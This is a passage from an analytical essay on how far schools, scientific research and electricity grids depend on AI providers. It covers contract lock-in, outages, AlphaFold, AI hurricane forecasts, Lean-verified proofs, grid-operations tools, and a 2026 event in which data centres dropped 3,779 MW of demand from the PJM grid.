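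Short contracts let the buyer leave and the seller change the terms. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced that the yearly price of a staff account had fallen from $240 to $144 and that accounts now had daily usage limits. CSU currently pays about $24 a year per person. If OpenAI charged CSU the UC Davis price, covering everybody would cost about $77 million a year. CSU could refuse, but this would be harder if many courses had come to assume that every student has an account.

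One institution's adoption of an AI tool can also encourage another's. TalTech, a technical university in Tallinn, says it offers ChatGPT Edu partly because its future students will already know it from school. This is a mild form of lock-in that doesn't require a long contract.

### A bad day in exam season and a redesigned course

If ChatGPT stopped working for a day during a university's exams, handwritten exams would still go ahead. Students would mainly lose help with revision and coursework, such as explanations, summaries and outlines. Within an hour, most would have opened another chatbot or gone back to their notes. CSU's students already have other options, since The Orion's *part 1 chatting it up with high priced bots* lists Microsoft Copilot and Gemini among the tools on the university's AI site, though they aren't available on every campus. After a day, a few students with an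 essay due that night may have a bad night and lose marks because they hand in worse work or miss the deadline. Restoring the service wouldn't undo a missed deadline unless the university extended it.

Stephenson and Armstrong describe universities that now set some assessments without AI and design others to include it. Assessments that require AI are more vulnerable to outages, which would force the university to postpone them or to mark students who had access to the AI alongside students who didn't.

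When a tool is lost for good, most of the disruption comes later. A teacher who has built a course around ChatGPT might not notice much on the first day, but over the next month they would have to rewrite assignments and marking criteria while still teaching. Students halfway through a project might have to start again. Visak wrote that schools can adopt a new technology in a couple of months but that teaching takes years to change. There is no obvious reason why changing it back would be quick.

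How much losing an AI provider would disrupt a school depends on how it has redesigned its lessons. Visak describes Estonian schools where pupils debate with an AI or check its answers against original sources. Those lessons would work with almost any chatbot. Other schools have restructured lessons so that pupils have to show their working, and those lessons would work without AI. Courses that use custom chatbots built inside ChatGPT Edu would be the hardest to move, because somebody would have to rebuild each chatbot on a new provider's system. CSU's San Bernardino campus lets staff and students build these chatbots.

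Even the worst of these cases is far less serious than a hospital losing power, because a disrupted course is unlikely to kill anyone. The total damage could still be large if all of a country's teachers had to rewrite their courses in the same term, and some of it, such as a pupil's poorly taught final year, is hard to repair later.

### Are schools only experimenting?

Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers in five Estonian schools and reports wide gaps between the schools. In some, people didn't know how to create an account. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reported in November 2026 that the bigger changes in teaching were still to come and that schools were still working out rules for AI. Some pupils refuse to use it at all, according to Visak in ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*.

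California looks similar. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47% of CSU's staff and students have activated their accounts. The university doesn't require anyone to use AI in class, and by April 2026 only 0.7% of students had finished its voluntary training. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) describes an October protest at San Diego State by students who want the contract cancelled. CSU probably doesn't depend much on the service, since students can campaign against it without disrupting their own classes.

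But this evidence concerns institutions and their contracts much more than students. Many Estonian pupils who dislike ITI go back to ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster. They would hardly notice if AI Leap ended tomorrow, but a long ChatGPT outage would affect them even if their school had never bought anything from OpenAI. Two CSU professors who support the contract argue that without it, some students would fall back on the free version, which has tighter limits and weaker data protection. If they are right, cancelling would reduce privacy and equal access at CSU but leave students' use of AI largely unchanged.

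So any heavier dependence is in how individual students work, which contracts and account numbers can't measure. The Innovator mentions experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils who lost access to AI then did worse than classmates who had never had it.

Estonia could soon provide a better test of how much institutions depend on AI. AI Leap's agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and the foundation wants a provider that can supply at least 20,000 pupils and 10,000 teachers from March, for up to €2 million before tax. If it chooses a different company, Estonia will have to move a national school service to another model in the middle of a school year. The number of weeks teachers need to get their lessons working again would be the first real measurement of how much a country's schools depend on one provider.

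## How much does science depend on AI?

Like students, scientists mostly started using chatbots on their own, and many now use them to search the literature and to write. They could do most of that work without AI, but more slowly. Science depends more heavily on AI for a few tasks that people can't do by hand, such as predicting the shapes of millions of proteins. Even for these tasks, scientists don't always depend on the company that made the model.

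### Surveys and telltale words

*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a survey of 10,480 researchers worldwide, which the publisher Springer Nature ran in March 2026. Nearly half frequently used AI to gather information and edit text, and fewer used it to review papers. About 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience were frequent users, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more.

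Surveys that count any use of AI give higher figures, but the figures vary. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* is based on an August 2025 survey of 2,430 people. *Elsevier reports*, an article on Cursor, a Dutch university's news site, gives 58% for a survey of 3,200 researchers by Elsevier, another publisher. The gap is too wide to reflect a real change within a few months, so question wording or the choice of respondents probably explains much of it.

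General-purpose models made up 76% of the tools that researchers named in the Springer Nature survey. Only 11% of respondents said their institution paid for their main AI tool, so most laboratories probably have no contract for the AI their staff use.

The text of papers provides a check on what researchers report about their use of AI. Kobak and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used LLMs (large language models, the models behind chatbots) on at least 10% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

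Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to 1.19 million open-access papers. Their 379 marker words included very ordinary ones, such as "these." If the steady trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025, but 50% did.

The gap of 17 percentage points is a minimum for the share of abstracts that authors wrote or edited with AI. It is too low, because a third of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. AI can only have added the word to the 67% that would otherwise have lacked it, so the true share is at least 17/67, or 25%. In general:

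*AI share ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)*

Here *q* is the share of papers that contain the word, and *p* is the share expected without AI.

Counting papers with a single word misses every AI-edited paper that doesn't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with groups of words, counting papers with at least one word from the group, and kept the group that gave the highest reliable minimum. If nearly all AI-edited papers contain at least one of the words, this minimum is close to the true share. In simulations with a known answer, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

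By this method, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts from December 2025 showed signs of AI help. The estimate for 2024 abstracts was 31%, about three times the earlier minimum.

The weak point is *p*, since nobody can observe how scientists would have written in 2025 without AI. Some may have picked up words that AI overuses from reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high. Others avoid words like "delves" because readers now associate them with AI, which would make it too low. A paper also counts if AI helped with a single paragraph, so the 89% is very weak evidence of how much of each paper AI wrote.

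Differences between sections and countries are more useful for judging dependence. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results, as in the Methods section. In 2025, 37% of papers from countries where most people speak English as a first language showed signs of AI, compared with 72% of papers from other countries. If chatbots disappeared, a biologist in Seoul might have to go back to paying an editor, while one in Leeds might lose some convenience.

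### AlphaFold and the hurricane forecasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, and anyone can download them. DeepMind has also released the code and parameters of AlphaFold 2, the version that made most of those predictions.

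If DeepMind closed tomorrow, biologists could still look up predicted protein structures in a stored copy of the AlphaFold database or run AlphaFold 2 on new proteins. They would mainly lose future improvements. So although biology depends a great deal on AlphaFold's predictions, it depends only slightly on DeepMind's continued service. Users of AlphaFold 3 depend more on DeepMind, because it restricts who can have the model's parameters and what they can use them for.

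Weather forecasts can't be stored in the same way, since they soon go out of date. Conventional forecasting programs simulate the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes. Public forecasting services now use them alongside physics-based programs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, has run its own AI model in addition to its physics-based one since 2025.

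The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The three-day forecasts from DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Human forecasters compare its forecasts with those of other models before they issue the official forecast.

Hurricane forecasters don't simply copy DeepMind's model. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that up to early September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. The official forecasts would have been about as accurate as the model if the forecasters had just followed it.

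If the AI model failed during a storm, the centre could still issue a forecast from the physics-based systems, but it would probably be less accurate. Officials might then evacuate the wrong stretch of coast, or a much longer one than necessary. The physics-based systems also combine readings from satellites, balloons and ships into an estimate of the current weather, which most AI models need as a starting point. A weather service that closed these systems to save money would lose its fallback and might be unable to run the AI model either.

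A scientist who uses a chatbot has no stored copy or public service to rely on, and the provider can change or retire the model at any time.

### Proofs that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

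The program that does the checking, called the kernel, compares each step with a small set of logical rules and isn't an AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof in about a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the file proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false one.

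None of these checks required Claude, so mathematicians could still check the proof the same way if Anthropic withdrew all its models. ENTER.CO reports that someone rebuilt the file on a computer with no network connection and that all 61.5 billion bytes matched.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced on 6 November that it had found a proof with an Anthropic model that was not public (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). PSI published its code, so anyone can rerun the checks (Infobae, *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema*, 2026). A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture.

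The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepted an AI proof of it before understanding the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he said he did so because the proof had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

Finding the proof depended much more on Anthropic. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which PSI was using before its release. The public can use it now, but at the time only people Anthropic had chosen could have found the proof this way. PSI also kept the result quiet until the release approached. Aaronson had known about it for several weeks but couldn't tell anyone.

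Mathematicians don't necessarily need Anthropic in particular. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. The conjecture implies that one calculation on a grid of numbers is far harder than another that looks similar. But few organisations can afford work on this scale. ENTER.CO says OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel to work on part of another famous problem.

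If all these companies withdrew their models, the main effect on mathematics would be slower progress. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture without AI, given some more years.

Understanding a proof is harder than checking it, and mathematicians may need AI for both. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and Aaronson (2026) noted in *Shtetl-Optimized* that only some had Lean certificates. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked OpenAI's own Astra model to piece together claims scattered across it. When a result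 has no certificate, readers may need an AI provider's help even to decide whether it is right.

### Experiments that can't be repeated

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Suppose a political scientist uses a chatbot to sort 50,000 newspaper articles by their attitude to immigration. If the results are saved, other researchers can check the statistics. To repeat the sorting, they would have to run the same model on the same articles, and the company may have retired that model.

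In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a model that wrote computer code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred papers had used it. OpenAI restored access for researchers after they complained. If it had refused, they would have had no other way to run the model.

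A finding doesn't become false when the model used to produce it is retired. Other researchers can repeat the study with a newer model, and if they get the same result, that is better evidence than an exact rerun. But if the result changes, they may not be able to tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models behave differently.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using a model they can keep. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used BERT, an open-weight language model, to sort millions of papers for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Another team could run the same model in twenty years. Newer open-weight models make this possible for harder tasks too, although the best of them are less capable than the best commercial models.

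### More papers, fewer topics

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Hao and colleagues examined how AI affects scientists' careers and the range of subjects they study. They used the language model BERT to classify 41.3 million papers by their titles and abstracts. The papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. BERT identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, whose authors had used AI in their research. It scored 0.875 out of 1 when checked against experts' labels, on a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed papers.

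Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by mapping each paper to a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely batches of AI papers and other papers were spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Engagement between scientists in follow-up work was also 22% lower. The best explanation they found was that scientists use AI most in areas that already have plenty of data. A topic's popularity or funding explained almost nothing.

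The career figures may overstate how much AI helps scientists. A scientist who publishes ten papers a year has more chances to use AI in one of them than a scientist who publishes one, so productive scientists are more likely to count as AI users. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't rule out differences in ambition or money. The narrowing could also be partly an effect of how it was measured, since papers that all describe neural networks might look alike even when their subjects differ. Most of the data predate chatbots. The results for generative AI point the same way but are preliminary.

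Still, if AI does draw scientists towards topics with plenty of data, an outage wouldn't reveal all of its influence, because it wouldn't show which questions they had stopped asking.

The study also found that AI research teams had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If AI is the reason for the difference, a team that lost access to AI would also be short of people who could do the work by hand.

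### The Genesis Mission

The US government wants to make AI part of the basic equipment of its laboratories. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes a plan to connect the department's 17 national laboratories, with their supercomputers, data and scientific instruments, through a single AI platform. The mission's director, Darío Gil, called it "an internet of science" in a talk covered in *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He hopes AI systems will propose hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results.

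The programme has grown quickly. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 20 federal agencies had joined by July 2026 and committed more than $5 billion in total. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects in October. The platform is still new. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* notes that the executive order required a demonstration of its first capabilities only by mid-2026.

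The department has partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that technology companies were contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium that links them with laboratories and universities. Credits usually pay for a company's own services. When the credits run out, a laboratory that has built its experiments around those services will have to find money to continue or rebuild the experiments with something else.

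Other parts of the programme would outlast any one company. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is getting two new computing systems, Discovery and Lux. The National Science Foundation is spending more than $400 million on 20 test beds and $100 million on data sets modelled on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. Laboratories can also keep a company's model on their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An outage at OpenAI wouldn't stop that model from working, though the laboratory would still depend on OpenAI for new versions.

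Most Genesis projects are only months old, so losing the companies' models today would delay plans more than it would halt work in laboratories. That could change within a few years if laboratories start running their instruments through AI systems.

### If the models disappeared

The effects would differ widely between uses. The entries below are estimates.

| Use | Lost after a day | Lost after a month | Substitute | Recovery | Main harm |
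|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and writing | A few hours' work | Some papers, especially by authors writing in a second language | Another chatbot, search engines, human editors | Immediate | Delay |
| Looking up protein shapes | Nothing, if somebody has a copy | Almost nothing | Stored copies, AlphaFold 2, laboratory work | As soon as a copy is online | Delay |
| Forecasting hurricanes | Some accuracy | The same, at greater cost in storm season | Physics-based models and human forecasters | The next forecast | Injury or death, if a storm is near |
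| Finding proofs | Almost nothing | Results that would otherwise have come sooner | Another provider, mathematicians | Days or weeks | Delay |
| Analysing data with a company's model | Unfinished analyses | Exact repeats of published studies | Saved results, an open-weight model | Possibly never | Errors that nobody can trace |

Only the loss of the hurricane model could plausibly contribute to deaths within days, and forecasters have kept a working substitute. The damage to reproducibility is slower and would barely show up in a one-day outage. Even after a company restores its service, it may never bring back the model that a study used in 2024.

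## How much does the energy system depend on AI?

Power companies have used specialised AI for years, mainly to forecast demand and maintain equipment, and some are now adding language models to advise their staff. If those language models all stopped working, the power supply would continue. AI depends on the power system much more than the reverse, and its data centres are now large enough to disturb the grid that supplies them.

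### Keeping the grid balanced

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. Operators monitor this balance through the grid's frequency, which in North America should be 60 hertz, or cycles per second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it moves too far in either direction, equipment disconnects to protect itself, which can worsen the imbalance and cause a blackout.

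Grid operators do much of their work a day ahead. They forecast demand hour by hour, estimate the output of wind and solar farms, and schedule enough power stations to meet demand with some in reserve. They also check that the grid could survive the sudden loss of a large power station or line. On the day, they adjust output every few minutes, while automatic controls correct smaller differences between supply and demand within seconds. Those controls, and the relays that disconnect a faulty line, don't need AI.

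Demand forecasting was one of the earliest uses of machine learning on the grid, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. A neural network, a type of computer program, learns from past records how demand varies with temperature, time of day and holidays, then predicts demand for the coming hours. The weather forecast it uses may also come from an AI model. If the network runs on the operator's own computers, an outage at a chatbot company won't affect it. But some utilities are turning to outside companies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is moving towards AI-driven forecasting through a partnership with Google.

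### How many utilities use it?

*AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey of grid operators. In the survey, 70% of operators used AI to manage and plan for their equipment and 54% to develop the grid, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. The last figure looks low, since demand forecasting is an old use of AI. Some operators may still rely on ordinary statistics, and others may not count their old forecasting software as AI.

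A newer American survey found a higher percentage for a different task. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of "utility innovation leaders" were deploying at least one AI application to handle requests to connect to the grid. Their job is to introduce new technology, and National Grid Partners invests in AI companies. In the same survey, 84% said their organisations took more than a year to get a project from pilot to full use, up from 66% in 2024. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, likewise concluded from its own trials that realising AI's potential would take time.

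Regulators don't know the full extent of AI use either. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026) reports that the regulators were worried about "growing dependency". The following month, Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review because the extent of AI use by the state's utilities wasn't public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

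### Language models in California's grid operations

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses language models in its daily work. The fullest account is *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Salah Khuhro's write-up of a July 2026 panel discussion. Khuhro is senior vice-president of OATI, the company that sells CAISO the software. The paper describes a system that helps staff review outages, most of which are planned. For example, when a power station's owner wants to shut down a turbine for repairs, CAISO has to check that the grid can do without it.

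CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 outage requests from power stations and 200 for transmission lines every day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. AI agents now process more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes. They check the modelling and the effect on the electricity market, compare each request with past outages and flag anything odd. Reviewers read the results in the morning and make the decisions. Other agents monitor critical outages and answer questions about operating procedures, with citations.

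The eight minutes and the 40 hours aren't directly comparable, because people still review the requests. Khuhro gives no figure for the staff time saved or for how many problems the agents miss. If the agents stopped working, CAISO could go back to checking everything by hand as long as it still had the staff, since 40 hours is a day's work for five people. The software runs only in OATI's own data centres, so CAISO depends on OATI to keep it running rather than on a large cloud company.

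### Advice from the laboratories

US national laboratories are developing tools that would work closer to the control room. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, published a report in 2024 on eGridGPT, its generative AI assistant for control rooms. NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes newer agents that prepare a planning study, run the laboratory's existing grid simulations and summarise the results. These agents are still in development, and human experts must check their assumptions and approve any decision.

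Researchers link language models to conventional simulations because the models make mistakes about grids. At the July panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) said that the models invent categories of data and sometimes write a query in the wrong computer language. In PNNL's design, the agent passes the calculation to conventional software, which works out how power would flow through the lines. The agent can then test its recommendation by simulating the loss of a line or power station. An invented answer may fail that test, but only if the grid data are correct and up to date. PNNL is also testing AI tools with Amazon Web Services in a research control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

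Using AI to sort alarms is at an earlier stage. A serious fault can set off many alarms at once, and an assistant that picked out the original cause would save valuable minutes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, is still exploring whether AI can safely handle live alarms and operating data.

Other laboratories are building foundation models for the grid that learn from voltages, power flows and frequency rather than text. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says they can finish a study of a new data centre's connection in minutes, where current methods take months or years, according to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same kind of planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Losing such a tool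 would mostly delay planners, though a backlog could build up quickly if the planning department had shrunk.

Most AI that acts without human approval operates outside the control room. For example, it turns heating up or down in large buildings or moves a washing machine's cycle to the evening. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of a very cold week in Europe in which the heating controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A country that closed an old power station, relying on those reserves instead, would depend on the software most during a week like that.

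RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. The simulated grid worked well until it had "a critical mass of AI-enabled operators". Its performance then slipped because the operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected decisions. No real grid has yet shown this effect. If it is real, testing one company's AI on its own would not reveal it.

Utilities may also struggle to find out what went wrong after a mistake. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why." The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued principles for using AI with industrial equipment, which begin with understanding the technology and considering whether to use it (Wills, *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*).

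### Large gains on paper

The best-known estimates of what AI could do for energy come from the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* (2025). It projected that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on existing transmission lines and, by 2035, save up to $110 billion a year in running and maintaining power stations. Both figures are upper limits in a scenario where companies adopt today's AI applications widely and overcome many of the current barriers. The IEA did not predict that the industry would reach these limits.

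The extra transmission capacity comes largely from knowing the weather along each line. A line heats up as it carries more current, and operators have traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day. Wind and cold air cool the line, so it can often carry more. AI can estimate local conditions well enough for operators to adjust the limit safely as the weather changes.

Progress has been slower than the scenario assumes. In 2026, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that the energy sector was not yet taking full advantage of AI, and that the main reasons included a shortage of digital skills and data. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds that policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

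If the gains do occur, they could create a dependence that hardly exists today. Suppose AI lets a line carry 1,150 megawatts (MW) instead of 1,000. An operator who loses the AI in the first week goes back to the old limit and buys some electricity at a higher price. After ten years, the operator may have cancelled plans for a second line because the first one seemed sufficient. If the operator then lost the AI on a day of very high demand, it might have to cut off some customers.

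### Applying the five questions

Researchers have published little about what happens when a utility loses an AI tool, so the table gives estimates.

| Function | Advises or acts | Lost within a day | Lost after a month | Substitute | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Advises; staff set the schedule | Some accuracy | Money, on extra reserves | Older statistical methods, another supplier | Cost; shortages on an extreme day |
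| Reviewing planned outages | Advises | Staff time | More staff time, and some repairs run late | Reviewers with ordinary grid software | Delay |
| Spotting worn equipment | Advises | Almost nothing | Some early warnings | Regular inspections | Local power cuts |
| Setting line limits by the weather | Mostly advises | Some capacity | The same; much more if new lines were cancelled | Fixed limits | Cost; at worst, power cuts |
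| Adjusting heating and appliances | Acts | Some savings | Savings and reserves | Timers and thermostats | Cost; tighter supply in a cold spell |

An hour without any of these tools would matter little on an ordinary day, because the operator already has a schedule and reserves. Recovery would mostly be quick too, since a demand forecast is useful again the next time it runs, but inspectors might need weeks to catch up on equipment they hadn't checked.

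A wrong forecast can do more damage than a missing one. Operators who know they have lost their best forecast can keep more power stations ready, but if a forecast is too low and looks normal, they may not find out until demand exceeds it. On a grid with 100,000 MW of demand, a 1% error is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### When 3,800 megawatts left the grid

The IEA found that data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for total electricity demand. According to Eco-Business, the agency expects their consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be around 3% of the world's total. That share is modest, but data centres cluster geographically. Northern Virginia has so many that a single power line fault can affect thousands of megawatts of demand.

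PJM and the local utility, Dominion, have described what happened at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure caused a 230,000-volt line to shut down automatically, as it should. Nearby data centres detected the disturbance, disconnected from the grid and switched to their own backup power, removing 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused other data centres to disconnect as well, removing another 1,099 MW.

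Across PJM, demand fell by 3,779 MW, or 3.8%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. (The two waves add up to slightly more, perhaps because demand elsewhere was rising that morning.) Power stations were suddenly producing too much, so the frequency rose above 60 hertz. PJM's control room reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed. The grid had no significant reliability problems, but this was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, and more than twice the size of similar ones in 2024 and 2025.

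The data centres' equipment worked as intended. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, points out that switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while an interruption to its computers is very expensive. Owners therefore choose cautious settings. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of devices reacted to the same fault in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a weakness.

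Such a setting had already caused trouble in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, examined the event in *Incident Review Large Load Loss*. A line had failed, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. According to POWER Magazine, many data centres counted the voltage dips and disconnected after the third. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that point and stayed off for hours, in many cases because someone had to reconnect it by hand.

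Regulators are now writing rules for data centres, which NERC's standards don't yet cover. In May 2026, NERC (2026) issued an alert telling the organisations that run the grid to take immediate action on modelling, monitoring and protection. Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of December. According to PJM, requirements for data centres to stay connected through minor disturbances are likely to follow in 2027. Texas introduced its own in August 2026.

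People using AI on the morning of 22 July may have noticed nothing, because data centres have backup power to keep their computers running. But in a long regional blackout, data centres would need fuel deliveries, and the network links to their users might also fail. A utility that used a distant AI service to help restore power could then lose access to that service. EPRI's applications can avoid this by running an open-weight model on a utility's own computers, where the control room's emergency generators can power it.

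## How few models stand behind these uses, and what if they share a fault?

The data centres that disconnected together in July 2026 had the same designs, and AI systems can likewise share a weakness. Three providers supply the models behind most AI systems in use, so a fault in one model could affect many hospitals, schools and utilities at once. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

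### Counting the providers

Good data on market shares is hard to find. The share for models below comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents. Its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The shares for cloud and chips are from 2023 and come from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

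| Layer | Largest suppliers | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three providers | Over 80% | AI deployments, which is not the same as users, money or important work |
| Cloud | Three companies | 74% | The worldwide cloud market, including storage, websites and other work that isn't AI |
| Chips | Nvidia | 90% | The market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations |

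None of these figures is specific to hospitals, schools or utilities. The cloud and chip shares also predate much of the recent construction. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025.

The OECD also has evidence that the market for models is competitive. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight, and a model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow because few companies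 control chips, computing power and data.

Falling prices and new entrants are good for customers, but if most customers switch from last year's best model to this year's, they will still share the same model and its faults. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns that the US industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar weaknesses and blind spots.

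Open-weight models make a hospital less dependent on any one provider, but they are less varied than their number suggests, because developers often build new ones by adapting an existing one. A hospital and its software supplier could choose models with different names that are still closely related.

### One model, the same person everywhere

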